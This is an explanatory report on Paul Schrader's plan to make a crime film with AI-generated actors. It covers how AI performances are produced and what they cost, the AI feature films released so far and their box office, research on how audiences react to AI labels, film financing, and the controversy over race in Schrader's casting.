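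An AI actor's voice can come from the video model or from a separate program. Veo 3 generates speech along with the picture, so the lips and words start in sync. A director who wants one voice throughout a film can instead make the speech in a program such as ElevenLabs, which Particle6 used for copying voices and making fixes, and have another model redraw the mouth to fit. Getting the delivery right is harder than getting the words pronounced correctly. In *AI Commissioner* a character asks whether Tilly can cry on Graham Norton's chat show, and the early versions stressed the wrong part of the line. Van der Velden had to keep looking for words that would make the voice sound more doubtful.

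The alternative is to have a human act the scene. Software tracks the performer's face and body in the footage, and the video model generates the character making the same movements. In older motion capture, artists first had to build a three-dimensional figure to animate, but here a few reference images can take its place. Van der Velden combines both methods for Tilly to get the best performance. For a director who knows exactly how a line should sound, acting it out must often be quicker than describing it, but it requires the human performer that Schrader said he wanted to do without.

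After that, the director chooses takes and an editor cuts them together. Particle6 used ordinary editing software for this, plus programs to clean up the sound and sharpen the picture. The one large difference from a normal edit is that the filmmakers can still rewrite the script. If a line doesn't work, van der Velden said, "You can just say, oh, change that line completely."

### Two minutes with two brothers

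Suppose Schrader wants a two-minute scene in which the corrupt policeman and the drug dealer talk across a kitchen table. If the average shot lasts five seconds, the scene needs 24 shots. Ten might show the policeman, ten the dealer and four both men. If the model returns eight-second clips, as Veo 3 did in 2025, one clip covers each shot with some room to cut.

The amount of work then depends on how many takes he throws away. The rates below are assumptions chosen to show how quickly the total grows.

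| Share of takes rejected | Takes per shot kept | Takes for the scene | Footage generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 96 | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 240 | 32 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 480 | 64 minutes |

At the middle rate, Schrader would make 240 judgements about whether a take was good enough. Before generating each shot, he would also have to decide at least the framing, where the man looks, how he says the line and what his hands do, which adds 96 decisions. Choosing where each shot begins and ends adds another 48, for a total of 384. Many details would still be left to the model. For example, people blink around 15 times a minute, so the scene would include about 30 blinks that no one had specified.

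The software would probably cost very little. Coerte Voorhees's brother John, who produced the Kilmer film, put the cost of its AI in "the thousands" for about 77 minutes of Kilmer on screen. If that means less than $10,000, the AI cost no more than $130 a minute. At that rate, the two brothers at their table would cost up to $260, or about a dollar a take over 240 takes. The figure is rough and presumably leaves out the value of Coerte's own time, which he says was most of a summer.

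Labor costs more than the software. Van der Velden estimated that the two-minute *AI Commissioner* took her about a month, including the script. At that speed, one person would need almost four years to make a 90-minute film. Schrader might work faster, because he already has a script, the tools have improved since then and he could hire a team. But a team would add to the cost, and *Take the Lead* needed 18 people for four minutes, among them a costume designer, a production designer and a comedy writer. Van der Velden usually estimates that AI takes half the time and half the money of conventional production, a much smaller saving than the price of the software suggests.

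### Where the acting goes wrong

The kitchen scene is a hard test because two people have to respond to each other. In October 2025, Tilly's public clips showed only monologues to the camera, and Michigan Public thought it was unclear whether she could play a scene with anyone else. Video models have improved too quickly in the 14 months since then for this to count as a limit today, but the reasons such scenes are difficult have changed less.

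One is the eyeline, the direction in which a character looks. When a film cuts between two people talking, one has to look slightly to the right of the camera and the other slightly to the left, at matching heights, or they won't seem to be looking at each other. Human actors mostly get this right by looking at the other person. In a generated close-up of the policeman there is no dealer to look at, so Schrader would have to specify the direction in the description or the starting image for each of the 20 single shots.

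Reactions have the same problem. An actor who is listening responds to how the other actor said the line in that take. If Schrader generates the dealer's threat in one clip and the policeman's face in another, the face is based on a written description of the threat, not on how the dealer delivered it. The result could still look convincing, since audiences are good at reading meaning into a face from the shot an editor puts next to it. But Schrader would have to go through takes himself to find a reaction that matches the line.

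Long takes are difficult because a shot longer than the model's maximum clip length has to continue from the end of the previous clip. Small errors in the face carry over and can build up, and there is no cut to hide them. This could matter more to Schrader than to most directors. As a young critic he wrote *Transcendental Style in Film*, a book about directors who keep a shot running after the action in it has ended.

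The Kilmer film is the best recent evidence on consistency, since the software is much the same and one character has to stay consistent for over an hour. Coerte Voorhees said in August that, right up to the release of a seven-minute clip, Kilmer had looked slightly older in some shots and slightly younger in others. He fixed this by correcting the shots. The fault therefore still occurred in mid-2026, but it could be removed, at least from seven minutes of footage. The film was still unreleased on December 3, when ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reported the release of another clip.

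Kilmer was also easier in some ways than an invented character would be. Voorhees could compare the results with the family's archive, recordings of the voice and a whole career of films. He watched *Heat* ten times, and his brother says he checked the digital face down to a mole on the left side of the jaw. There is nothing comparable to check the brothers in Schrader's film against. But the audience won't know what they are supposed to look like either, so a nose that came out wrong won't matter if it stays the same throughout the film.

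The brothers' accounts of how much they control are not entirely consistent. Coerte also told Vanity Fair in June that film-makers soon learn to leave as much as they can to the AI, because its ideas are often better than theirs. Perhaps he lets it generate the performance and then corrects the face. If so, he is the kind of author who selects from the model's output, and the hours go into getting Kilmer's likeness right.

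Van der Velden worked hard to get rid of wooden acting, and said her sketch wouldn't have worked if the characters had spoken "in a wooden way". Schrader may mind it less than other people do, and a few of the takes that Particle6 threw away might have suited him. He took his flat narration from Robert Bresson, who made his performers repeat their lines until the expression had gone out of them.

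## Whether a film without human actors can be made and find an audience

By early December 2026, filmmakers had completed about a dozen features made from AI-generated images, several with no human performer on screen, so such a film can be made. People also watch a lot of AI-generated drama, at least when it is short and on a phone. But nobody had reported a cinema profit for any of the features, and Schrader's test, which Geo News reported in May, requires a cinema profit from a film whose AI protagonist isn't a hybrid.

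### The features that exist

Several AI features already existed when Schrader told Vanity Fair in October 2025 that "we're only two years away from the first AI feature" (Ganz, 2025, *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*). WBOC's *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film*, a press release about the filmmaker Hooroo Jackson, dates Jackson's *Window Seat* to 2023 and puts its budget at $100. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an AI anime film made for $405, followed in 2024 and reached Amazon Prime. The Kannada-language romance *Love You* came out in India in 2025 on a reported budget of about a million rupees, or $12,000.

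Schrader may not have heard of these films, or he may have meant a film of ordinary size that plays in cinemas. Even by that standard he was too cautious, because a Chinese studio opened such a film a year later. If he meant a film that passes his own test, his forecast could still come true by October 2027.

Companies have repeatedly announced the first AI feature film. In January 2026, Dikenga Films presented *Brainstare* as proof that such films had arrived (PR Newswire, *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived*, 2026). A few months later, Higgsfield AI called its own *Hell Grind* "the world's first ever AI feature film", according to Fortress of Solitude.

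Higgsfield sells video-generation software and has made two features that show it off. The blog post *Cannes Featured A Fully AI-Generated Movie* (2026) describes *Hell Grind*, and Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) describes *The Cully Hill Boys*. In *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), the new company Fountain 0 announced a drama about a massacre in Iran. The two cinema releases are *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which Ganglani (2026) covers in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which Inquisitr covers in *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

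| Film | Length | Reported cost | People and time | On screen | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | $500,000 | 15 people, two weeks | AI actors | Cannes, May 2026 |
| *Dreams of Violets* | Feature length | Under $2,000 | Two directors, two months | AI actors | Tribeca Festival, 2026 |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 minutes | $2 million | Four weeks | Licensed celebrity likenesses | August 2026 |
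| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 100 minutes | $1.5 million | Nearly 100 people, two years | AI actors | Chinese cinemas, October 2026 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Not reported | Not reported | About 31 people, one year | Generated characters and, briefly, the musician Grimes | Los Angeles, December 2026 |

*Hell Grind*, *Dreams of Violets* and *Sanxingdui* appear to be all-AI-actor films. *The Cully Hill Boys* also has no human performers on screen, but its stars are digital replicas. Viewers may enjoy it because they already know the faces, so it is a poor test of whether audiences will accept invented actors.

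*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is harder to classify. According to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), generative AI created every image in it, but Inquisitr reports that Grimes makes a brief physical appearance. Both could be true if the filmmakers shot her and had software redraw the footage. Human actors also perform all the voices, so the film is a hybrid and, even if it became a hit, wouldn't meet Schrader's standard of using only AI actors.

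Most of the cost figures come from the films' makers, so they need some care. Higgsfield believes that *Hell Grind* would have cost around $50 million without AI, which assumes that somebody would have funded it at that price. Half the budget of *The Cully Hill Boys* went on AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for generation. That is about $9,000 for each finished minute, while the AI in the Val Kilmer film cost at most about $130 a minute. A production pays more if it discards more takes or uses better models, but Higgsfield may also have charged its own film the list price. The directors of *Dreams of Violets* probably left their own two months of work out of the budget.

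Making a film this way also carries an unusual risk, because the company that owns the software can shut it down. *Critterz*, a feature-length cartoon designed to show what OpenAI's video software, Sora, could do, missed its planned Cannes premiere because OpenAI shut Sora down. Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the producers now hoped to release it in early 2027. Replacing a video model is harder than replacing a camera, because a different model may draw the same character differently.

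The reviews of Higgsfield's films have been poor to middling. Fortress of Solitude called *Hell Grind* "cold, lifeless, boring, unoriginal, and cheap", though it was mostly discussing reactions to the trailer. Semafor was kinder to *The Cully Hill Boys* and thought the writing was its best feature, but Higgsfield had hired a human screenwriter. The images sometimes look over-polished, and one character takes a violent beating far too calmly. Semafor blamed the prompting and called this the equivalent of bad acting. This is another example of the problem with generated reactions, and *Three Guns at Dawn* will need many reactions to violence.

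### Ten thousand showings of *Sanxingdui*

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* is the best test so far of whether people will pay to see a film without human actors, because an established Chinese studio, Bona Film Group, made it and it had an ordinary release in cinemas. According to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026), the writer and director Yue Ming used no actors and worked with Shengshu Technology and its Vidu video platform. The team generated a large number of clips and then assembled the film from them. TechSpot found the film disjointed, which is a likely result of working in that order.

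The film opened on October 23, 2026. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) reports more than 10,000 showings on the first day and total takings of $181,000. Even if the film had earned all of that on the first day, it would have averaged about $18 a showing, or three people at $6 a ticket. A reporter from the news agency AFP found four people at one screening.

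Ticket sales had reached about 1.8 million yuan, or $270,000, after three weeks. TechSpot puts the production cost at tens of millions of yuan, while AFP's report *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives the company's own figure of just over 10 million. The film lost most of its budget on either figure. At the lower cost, ticket sales covered 18% of the budget, and cinemas keep roughly half of those sales.

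Bona's chief operating officer, Jiang Defu, stressed how hard it was to be "the first to be tested by the audience". The weak Chinese market explains very little of the film's poor result. Takings across the market were down 30% on the year before, but without that fall the film would still have made only about 2.6 million yuan.

About two-thirds of the money came in during the first four days. Most of the people who stayed away had therefore never seen the film, so its disjointed story can't have put them off directly. They were reacting to the idea of it, the trailer or the publicity. *Sanxingdui* also had no stars or well-known characters, and many such films fail with human casts, so Loynds goes too far in concluding that no one is interested in a wholly AI-generated film.

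Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public is "highly skeptical" of AI in major features but generally accepts it in short films. The market for microdramas, which are brief serials for phones, supports his point about short films. Ganglani cites a count by the magazine *Caixin* of more than 120,000 microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026. AI generated over 95% of them, up from almost none a year earlier, and some cost as little as $3,000.

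Those figures measure what companies released, not what people watched, but the industry would hardly have switched so completely if its viewers had left. Ganz quotes SAG-AFTRA as saying in September 2025 that, from what it had seen, "audiences aren't interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience," but many people soon watched a great deal of it. Michael Berry, another California professor, suggested to reporters that Chinese audiences see such content as cheap entertainment for their phones and won't pay cinema prices for it. If he is right, people will accept AI actors well before they will buy cinema tickets to see them.

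### *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and its billion views

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in one Los Angeles cinema on December 4 and is due for wide release in the United States on January 22, 2027. The director, Zack London, makes science fiction shorts online under the name Gossip Goblin. This is his first feature, a set of vignettes about a dying Earth. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, described the first reviews as mixed. No box office figures had been published by then, and a week's takings from one cinema would be weak evidence of demand.

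London has stressed the labour involved, saying that his team worked 60-hour weeks for a year and "It's not just, you know, I clicked a button and out came a movie." Based on the reported figures, the film took about fifty times as many working weeks as *Hell Grind*. He compares the technique to "a new form of CGI" that makes otherwise unaffordable images possible.

The producer, Edward Saatchi, is counting on London's following, which he puts at more than a billion views. He has some reason to, given recent box office figures. In the spring, *Backrooms*, by the YouTube filmmaker Kane Parsons, took $81.4 million in its first weekend in the US and Canada, according to *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (Masunaga, 2026). That film cost $10 million and starred Chiwetel Ejiofor.

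London's audience will make the January results hard to interpret. If *Gods Don't Give Gifts* does well, it may be because his fans came for him, and they would perhaps have come to a film with human actors too. Schrader also has admirers, but he doesn't have a billion views, and many of the loyal fans of *First Reformed* may dislike his plan.

### A star who works for nothing

In his May keynote, Schrader predicted that "carbon-based fools" would spend their money caring about "silicon-based creations". He said that once audiences cared about an AI star, for example one of the Clint Eastwood type, they would want to see him again. "Well, we know where that actor lives," he said, "and he works for nothing and he works 24 hours a day."

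Schrader doesn't think spectacle will make such a film succeed. In *Paul Schrader Predicts AI-Generated Protagonists Will Become Box Office Stars*, Hayes quotes him dismissing AI monsters as "jacked-up special effects on steroids". By that standard, most existing AI features are the wrong test, because they depict things that are obviously cheaper to generate than to film, such as a journey to hell, an AI apocalypse and a killer mollusk. *Dreams of Violets*, a drama about people, and *Three Guns at Dawn* are closer to what he has in mind.

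People may well care about a generated man for the length of a film, since they care about invented people in novels. But to be a star, his name would have to bring them back for the next film, and no AI actor has yet had a first hit. Eastwood is also an awkward example for Schrader, who says that AI can only combine what already exists. A generated Eastwood type would borrow a manner that a human actor spent decades making attractive.

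Using AI actors still costs money. Higgsfield spent about $1 million on tokens for *The Cully Hill Boys*, more than the entire production budget of *Obsession*, a horror film that was a hit in the same spring as *Backrooms*. AI actors do save wages, and they also avoid problems mentioned in Duke University's discussion of the economics, such as injuries, quarrels with the crew and damaged reputations. But someone still has to supervise the AI actor for those 24 hours and choose the takes.

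Schrader told the conference that Amazon's Albert Cheng doubted that AI protagonists would succeed. "I think he's just afraid," Schrader said. Cheng's published remarks are mostly about how to make films, not what audiences will accept. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up TV, Film Production* (2026), citing Reuters, reports his February remark that AI "can accelerate, but it won't replace" what humans bring. In March he went further in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026): "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors." One reason he gave was that a studio needs human input to protect its copyright.

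Around the time of the conference, Cheng told Masunaga that the idea that AI doesn't need people was "absolutely not true", because AI can't make decisions. He also thought AI could cut a show's cost to half, or even "almost a fifth", so he is not very afraid of the technology, but he may be afraid of how the public will react. Amazon had chosen to make Jorge Gutierrez's animated series *Punky Duck* with its AI tools, but he pulled out shortly after the conference because of an online backlash. The series didn't exist yet, so people can only have objected to how he was going to make it.

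Paul Levinson, who teaches communication at Fordham University, holds a view closer to Schrader's. He told Fordham Now that people eventually "aren't going to care that much" whether they are looking at an AI-generated image or a real person. He also expects that films with human actors may start to advertise the fact. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because the advertising would work only on people who still cared.

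### Disliking the label and disliking the film

A viewer can dislike an AI film because of what is on the screen or because they know AI was used to make it. Box office figures reflect both reasons together. Experiments can separate them by giving the same material different labels, although most have used something much smaller than a film.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used still images of faces, which the researchers first checked online with 169 people. They then showed 30 other people a mixture of real and generated faces while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely. Brain responses were equivalent for real and generated faces but changed with the labels. People also looked more often, and more briefly each time, when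 there was a label.

A label that contradicted a face's true origin prompted viewers to re-evaluate the face. If they couldn't tell the two kinds of face apart, a false label should have affected them no differently from a true one. They may have noticed more than they could report, or the result may be due to chance in a group of 30.

People seem to respond to video in a similar way. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people watching real and generated videos. Where they looked depended less on whether a video was real than on whether they thought it was. The researchers concluded that knowing AI might be involved can turn ordinary viewing into a search for mistakes. The videos showed physical scenes, not acting, but this is a serious problem for Schrader, who has publicly said how he means to make his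 film. Ben Affleck has been less open about his Netflix thriller *Animals*. He told an audience that he had used AI for "lots of things" in it but was hesitant to point them out, because films are meant to keep up an illusion.

Unlike those two experiments, *Know Your Author* (2026) measured enjoyment, using two short, uplifting stories written by an AI. Readers saw a story with an AI label, a human label or no label. On average, the AI label made almost no difference to their enjoyment, because it had opposite effects on readers with different attitudes to AI. And 14% couldn't remember the label they had seen just before reading.

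The readers' guesses about effort mattered more. Those who saw the AI label thought the story had taken much less time to write, and people who thought a story had taken longer tended to enjoy it more. The second link is only a correlation, since people may assume that a story they liked took a long time. But if people do enjoy a work more when they think it took effort, London is wise to talk about 60-hour weeks. Higgsfield's boast that *Hell Grind* took two weeks could put viewers off, and so could Schrader's stories about ideas that arrive in seconds.

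Music listeners reacted more strongly. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, in which everyone heard the same music but was told different things about its origin. People who believed that AI had made the music appreciated it less and felt it less intensely. The effect was stronger among those who thought only humans could be creative.

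An AI label puts off some viewers but not all, judging by a survey in *PaperTok* (2026), which tested short science videos. Of 100 viewers who learned that AI had made the videos, 36 trusted them less and 55 reported no effect. Among 18 researchers, 12 trusted them less. Trust matters more in a science video than in a noir, so the figures for a film might be lower, but sympathy for actors, which wasn't a factor in the science videos, could raise them.

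The performance itself also makes a difference, so labels can't be the whole explanation. *Synthetically Expressive* (2025) tested virtual characters with natural or synthetic gestures and voices, on a flat screen or in virtual reality. It measured three kinds of empathy: understanding what a character feels, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. Fully synthetic characters scored lower on understanding than characters with a natural voice, even those whose gestures were also synthetic. The published statistics imply about 220 participants. The combination of voice and gesture accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in understanding scores, a moderate effect, and made no clear difference to the other two kinds of empathy. Synthetic voices have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

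Film music is a weaker comparison. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025), 88 people watched videos with human or AI soundtracks. According to the music review, viewers' pupils widened more with the AI music, and they found the two about equally pleasant. But the pieces were different, so the result could be due to those particular tunes.

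These studies have tested faces, stories, music and clips, but *Three Guns at Dawn* would have to keep people interested in the same three men for an hour and a half. Viewers might forget the AI label after ten minutes, or the small mistakes might add up. Studies of whether people can spot generated video, like *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which used 36 silent clips, don't address this either, because a video can fool people without moving them.

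A better experiment would follow *What's Behind the Magic?* (2025), which staged two versions of a dance performance, one made with AI software and one without. It told half the audiences how their version was made before the show and the other half only afterwards. Someone could do the same by filming one short script, perhaps by Schrader, once with human actors and once with AI actors.

### What cartoons and puppets can prove

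Audiences don't need to see a living person on screen to care about a film. *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* was the first film of 2026 to take $1 billion worldwide (Fortune, 2026). *Coyote vs. Acme*, whose hero is a cartoon coyote, opened with an estimated $15.5 million (Coyle, 2026, *Warner Bros. axed ‘Coyote vs. Acme’ three years ago*). Audiences cared about puppet characters long before film existed. The Japanese playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon, who died in 1724, wrote at least 114 plays for the puppet theatre, including a tragedy about two lovers who kill themselves.

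Saatchi wants some of this goodwill for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. "So we're calling it animation," he said. He explained that the film felt more natural in that category and that his first job was to make cinema owners comfortable. The label suits London's mollusk better than it would suit Schrader's policeman.

Cartoon characters aren't meant to pass for real people. Chikamatsu thought that art belonged in the narrow space between the real and the unreal, and MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, connects his ideas with the modern theory that people warm to dolls and robots until they look almost human, and then find them eerie. Generated still faces may have got past that point, if brain responses to them match those to real faces. Movement is harder to get right. Audiences laugh when a cartoon coyote gets up after falling off a cliff, but when a man in a crime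 film hardly notices a beating, they think something is wrong with the film.

Mario and the coyote had also been famous for decades before these films, whereas Schrader's brothers will be new to audiences. Puppetry and animation also involve a good deal of human performance. Puppeteers move the puppets, animators work out each gesture, and Eric Bauza voices the coyote. Schrader could at least use human voices by hiring three actors. On the evidence about empathy, that might be the cheapest way to make people understand the brothers, if he is willing to combine human and AI performance.

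## Casting without actors: money, refusal and race

Within a few days in September 2026, Schrader gave two different reasons for using AI actors in *Three Guns at Dawn*. On September 6, The Playlist published his remark that Black actors had turned down a film with "no good Black people", and that when AI came along he "didn't need Black actors". After an outcry, he wrote to MovieMaker, in a message Giacomazzo quotes, that he could have found Black actors but "couldn't find three BANKABLE Black actors to sign on", meaning actors with names big enough to raise the money. He then made the brothers white and had the same trouble. He added that "AI actors need not be bankable".

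Taken literally, these statements conflict. If Schrader could have found Black actors, it isn't true that none of them wanted the parts. Both statements can be true only if "actors" meant stars when he spoke to The Playlist. He may have sent the script to a few famous Black actors, heard no from all of them and not considered anyone else. But white stars also turned down the white version, and a lack of good Black characters is unlikely to have been their reason. This counts against the motive he attributed to the Black stars. The white stars may have disliked the script, the fee or sharing the film with two equal leads, and the Black stars could have felt the same.

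Schrader was already thinking about well-known actors before the outcry, though the MovieMaker message could look like damage control. In remarks The A.V. Club relayed on September 4, he contrasted his generated characters with "name actors" and didn't mention race as an obstacle.

### What a star's name pays for

Independent producers have to raise most of a film's budget before they have anything to show. One common method is the pre-sale, in which a distributor agrees to buy the right to release the finished film in a country such as Germany. Buyers typically pay 10% on signing and the rest on delivery, according to *Pre-Sales*, a glossary entry from the entertainment data company Parrot Analytics. The producer takes the contracts to a bank, which marks down their value by 15–25% and lends against the remainder.

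Suppose a producer sells rights for $4 million. The buyers pay $400,000 at once and owe $3.6 million. If a bank discounts the amount owed by 20%, it lends $2.88 million, and the producer has $3.28 million to spend. For a $5 million film, the other $1.72 million has to come from investors, tax credits or a riskier loan. According to The Gotham's *Borrowing Against Pre-Sale Agreements*, some banks will lend more than the contracts are worth in exchange for higher fees, which is called gap financing.

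The bank wants to know that the distributor must accept any film that meets certain technical standards, however disappointing, and will still be in business when payment is due. The distributor, not the bank, takes the artistic risk, and it buys the film before it is made. It can look at the genre, the cast and how similar films have done, and a well-known actor also gives it something to advertise.

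The obstacle Schrader describes is real, because film markets sell projects partly on their casts. Screen Daily's list of projects for sale at the American Film Market in November 2025 names the stars of one thriller, Meryl Streep and Sigourney Weaver, before describing its plot. Screen Daily's *All AFM articles* reports "robust pre-sales" for *Rode to Ruin*, which has three big names, Michael Keaton, Morgan Freeman and Laura Linney. FilmTake, which covers film finance, found that films costing $10–15 million were nearly impossible to pre-sell in 2025 without a "meaningful cast", a very clear concept and a convincing release plan. FilmTake's *Cannes 2026* reports that buyers were also asking whether a cast meant anything "outside the festival bubble".

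### Three names or none

His argument is that the film needs three bankable actors, that he couldn't get them, and that AI actors don't have to be bankable.

Whether the film needs three stars depends partly on its budget, which Schrader hasn't disclosed. Buyers who insist on stars for a $12 million film may not insist on them for a $1 million one, and according to FilmTake, ultra-low-budget films can still survive if they are disciplined and aim at a narrow audience. Filmmakers also commonly cast one star alongside less famous actors, though that is harder with three brothers of equal importance.

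Schrader has also hired well-known actors cheaply. In AnOther's *Paul Schrader on Master Gardener* (2023), he said he cast Cedric Kyles in *First Reformed* and Tiffany Haddish in *The Card Counter* chiefly because comic performers who want dramatic roles will work for less. Richard Pryor had also worked for less on *Blue Collar* (1978), the first film Schrader directed. All three are Black. Schrader hasn't said whether he tried this with *Three Guns at Dawn*.

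Schrader is the only source for the claim that he couldn't get the actors, and the coverage names nobody who turned him down. Gizmodo found it hard to believe that no actor looking for work would take a part in a Schrader script with Antoine Fuqua as producer. The A.V. Club said plenty of actors are "dying to be in anything". These are good answers to what he told The Playlist, but not to what he told MovieMaker, because actors desperate for work are rarely bankable.

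Donaldson (2026), a longtime fan of Schrader's films, makes a better case in *Paul Schrader's AI Love Takes a Very Gross Turn*. She argues that good parts written by Schrader would have attracted Black actors, so the script must be bad. Otherwise, he may be inventing an excuse for cutting jobs, or people may be avoiding him for other reasons, such as an accusation of sexual assault reported in 2025, which his lawyer denied. But well-known actors have signed up with him since then, including Liam Hemsworth and Dianne Wiest for *Non Compos Mentis*. The problem was probably this script or what he could pay.

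AI actors don't have to be bankable, but this argument is incomplete because stars also bring in money. With an AI cast, Schrader would save the stars' fees but lose whatever distributors would have paid for the stars. He would gain financially only if the film became so cheap that he hardly needed the distributors' money. That is possible, given how little Fountain 0 says *Dreams of Violets* cost.

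Unknown human actors don't have to be bankable either. At an assumed rate of $1,500 a day, three of them would earn $90,000 for a 20-day shoot. Even double that would be a small part of a budget of several million dollars, most of which would go on the crew, locations, equipment and editing. If Schrader still means to build sets and shoot backgrounds, hiring three unknowns would add fairly little to the cost. If he generates everything, he could save a great deal because he wouldn't have to pay for a shoot.

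The shortage of stars therefore explains why Schrader gave up on casting them, but not why he chose AI over unknown actors. His admitted fascination with the technology better explains that choice.

### What a financier could rely on instead

Schrader's reputation has some value, since many people will at least look at a film by the writer of *Taxi Driver*, but his reputation did not keep the project from stalling.

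A lender could also take the film itself as collateral. CEPR describes how American film lenders record a legal claim to a registered film, which helps settle who gets paid first if the borrower defaults. That claim is worth less if other people can legally copy parts of the film, and American copyright protects only what humans create. A bank would want to know how much Schrader owned of the film's three brothers. Tax breaks may also be harder to get, because they usually reward spending in a particular place, and a fully generated film might not shoot anywhere.

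Technology companies are more promising backers. TechNode (2026) reports that *Hell Grind* had its Cannes premiere at a showcase held by Volcengine, the cloud business of the Chinese company ByteDance. Higgsfield produced the film using ByteDance's video model, Seedance 2.0. Both companies had software to sell, so the film could be worth its cost to them as an advertisement. Some investors also seem to like projects because they use AI. According to World of Reel, the writer and director Roger Avary couldn't get a film made until he turned to AI, and then had three on the way.

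For these backers, the AI is the draw, as a star would normally be. This is probably the best version of Schrader's financial argument, though it may work only while such films are a novelty.

Another approach is to keep the stars and generate everything around them. Doug Liman's *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* went to the Cannes market with AI-generated sets and three human stars, Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson. The newsletter Generative AI Art says this cut the budget from $300 million to $70 million, although it seems unlikely that anyone would have funded the film at the higher figure. Schrader could also license a digital replica of a star, which might satisfy a distributor. But the star would have to agree, and Schrader says the ones he wanted did not.

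Schrader predicted in May that audiences would come to care about AI stars, according to Geo News. If they do, those actors will be bankable too, and the owners of popular ones will presumably charge for them.

### Refusal as a check

Actors have some power over what a film shows because they can refuse to be in it. Their refusal acts as a check when it stops the film or leads the director to change something to win them over. This check is strongest when the film's funding depends on the actor. A casting director can easily replace an unknown who turns down the part of the corrupt policeman. But if every available star turns it down and distributors won't pay without one, the film doesn't get made, which is roughly what Schrader says happened. The need for bankable actors gave those few people a veto, and using AI actors removes it.

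An actor can also improve a film by objecting to the script, which an AI actor would perform as written. In *Master Gardener*, a former white supremacist becomes involved with Maya, a young woman of colour. Quintessa Swindell, who played Maya, told Schrader that Maya couldn't sleep with this man without first expressing her anger. "I did make a mistake," Schrader told AnOther, and he added a new scene before the sex scene.

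The check actors have is crude, and studios have one too. Far Out's *Why Paul Schrader had to change Harvey Keitel’s character in ‘Taxi Driver’* recounts how Columbia Pictures made Schrader turn the film's Black pimp into a white man, the part Keitel played. The studio's lawyers feared a riot if Robert De Niro's character killed a group of Black people at the end. Nobody seems to have asked Black actors or audiences about the change.

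Decades later the artist Arthur Jafa remade that scene with Black actors in the roles. In Artdaily's *A Taxi Driver remix recasts the climax*, Jafa calls Scorsese's original "the redacted version". Schrader told Grady in *Oh, Paul Schrader* that he liked the remake a lot. A Black artist had put the Black criminals back, so Schrader is right not to assume that such characters are off limits, although Jafa had actors who were willing to play them.

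Several critics object that AI lets Schrader ignore the people he is depicting. Film Stories' *“AI came along, and I didn’t need Black actors” says Paul Schrader* raises the concern that filmmakers will use AI to replace already marginalised groups and, perhaps worse, to tell stories those groups wouldn't want to promote. Donaldson says Schrader responded to the actors' refusal by deciding to "erase their autonomy". Chicago Defender's *Director Turns To AI After Black Actors Refuse Film*, a report from the Black Information Network, says the criticism is about bypassing concerns that Black actors had raised.

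The obvious reply is that writers have always invented characters without anyone's consent. A novelist could publish the story of these three brothers without asking anyone in South Central Los Angeles. If novelists had to ask, we would have lost many good books about people who behave badly. A few film stars would also be an odd choice to speak for the neighbourhood.

This reply defends the script well enough, but it is a weaker defence of generating the cast. Readers know that a novelist made up the characters, but viewers who see what looks like a Black actor may assume that a Black man read the part and thought it worth playing, when nobody did. Schrader's software may also have been trained on actors' work "without permission or compensation", the union's complaint about Tilly Norwood in a statement carried by ArcaMax. If so, Black actors' past performances could help to create parts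 that those actors would have turned down.

The seriousness of the objection depends on which of Schrader's explanations is true. If Black actors refused because of how the film portrays Black people, he asked for their judgement, got it and found a way around it. If they refused over money or the quality of the script, he hasn't overruled anyone's opinion about race, but he may never have heard one either.

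### The exchange with Boots Riley

The filmmaker Boots Riley, whose film *I Love Boosters* follows three Black women who steal luxury goods, called the claim that Black actors wouldn't play criminals "a f*cking lie", Giacomazzo reports. Riley was already hostile to Hollywood's embrace of AI. *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company* (Welch, 2026) covered an earlier attack in June.

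Schrader replied that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" could not be compared with a corrupt policeman, a drug lord and a serial sexual predator. He has a point, since audiences can enjoy watching people rob an expensive shop, and an actor might happily play a thief but not a rapist. By his account, the actors had also objected to a film with no *good* Black people, and a likeable shoplifter may well count as good. Riley's film disproves the broad claim that Black actors won't play criminals, but it doesn't show that they would accept roles like the ones Schrader describes.

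Denzel Washington won an Oscar for playing a corrupt and murderous detective in Fuqua's *Training Day*, which is harder for Schrader to explain. Schrader could answer that a star might play one villain but still avoid a film in which every Black character is a villain.

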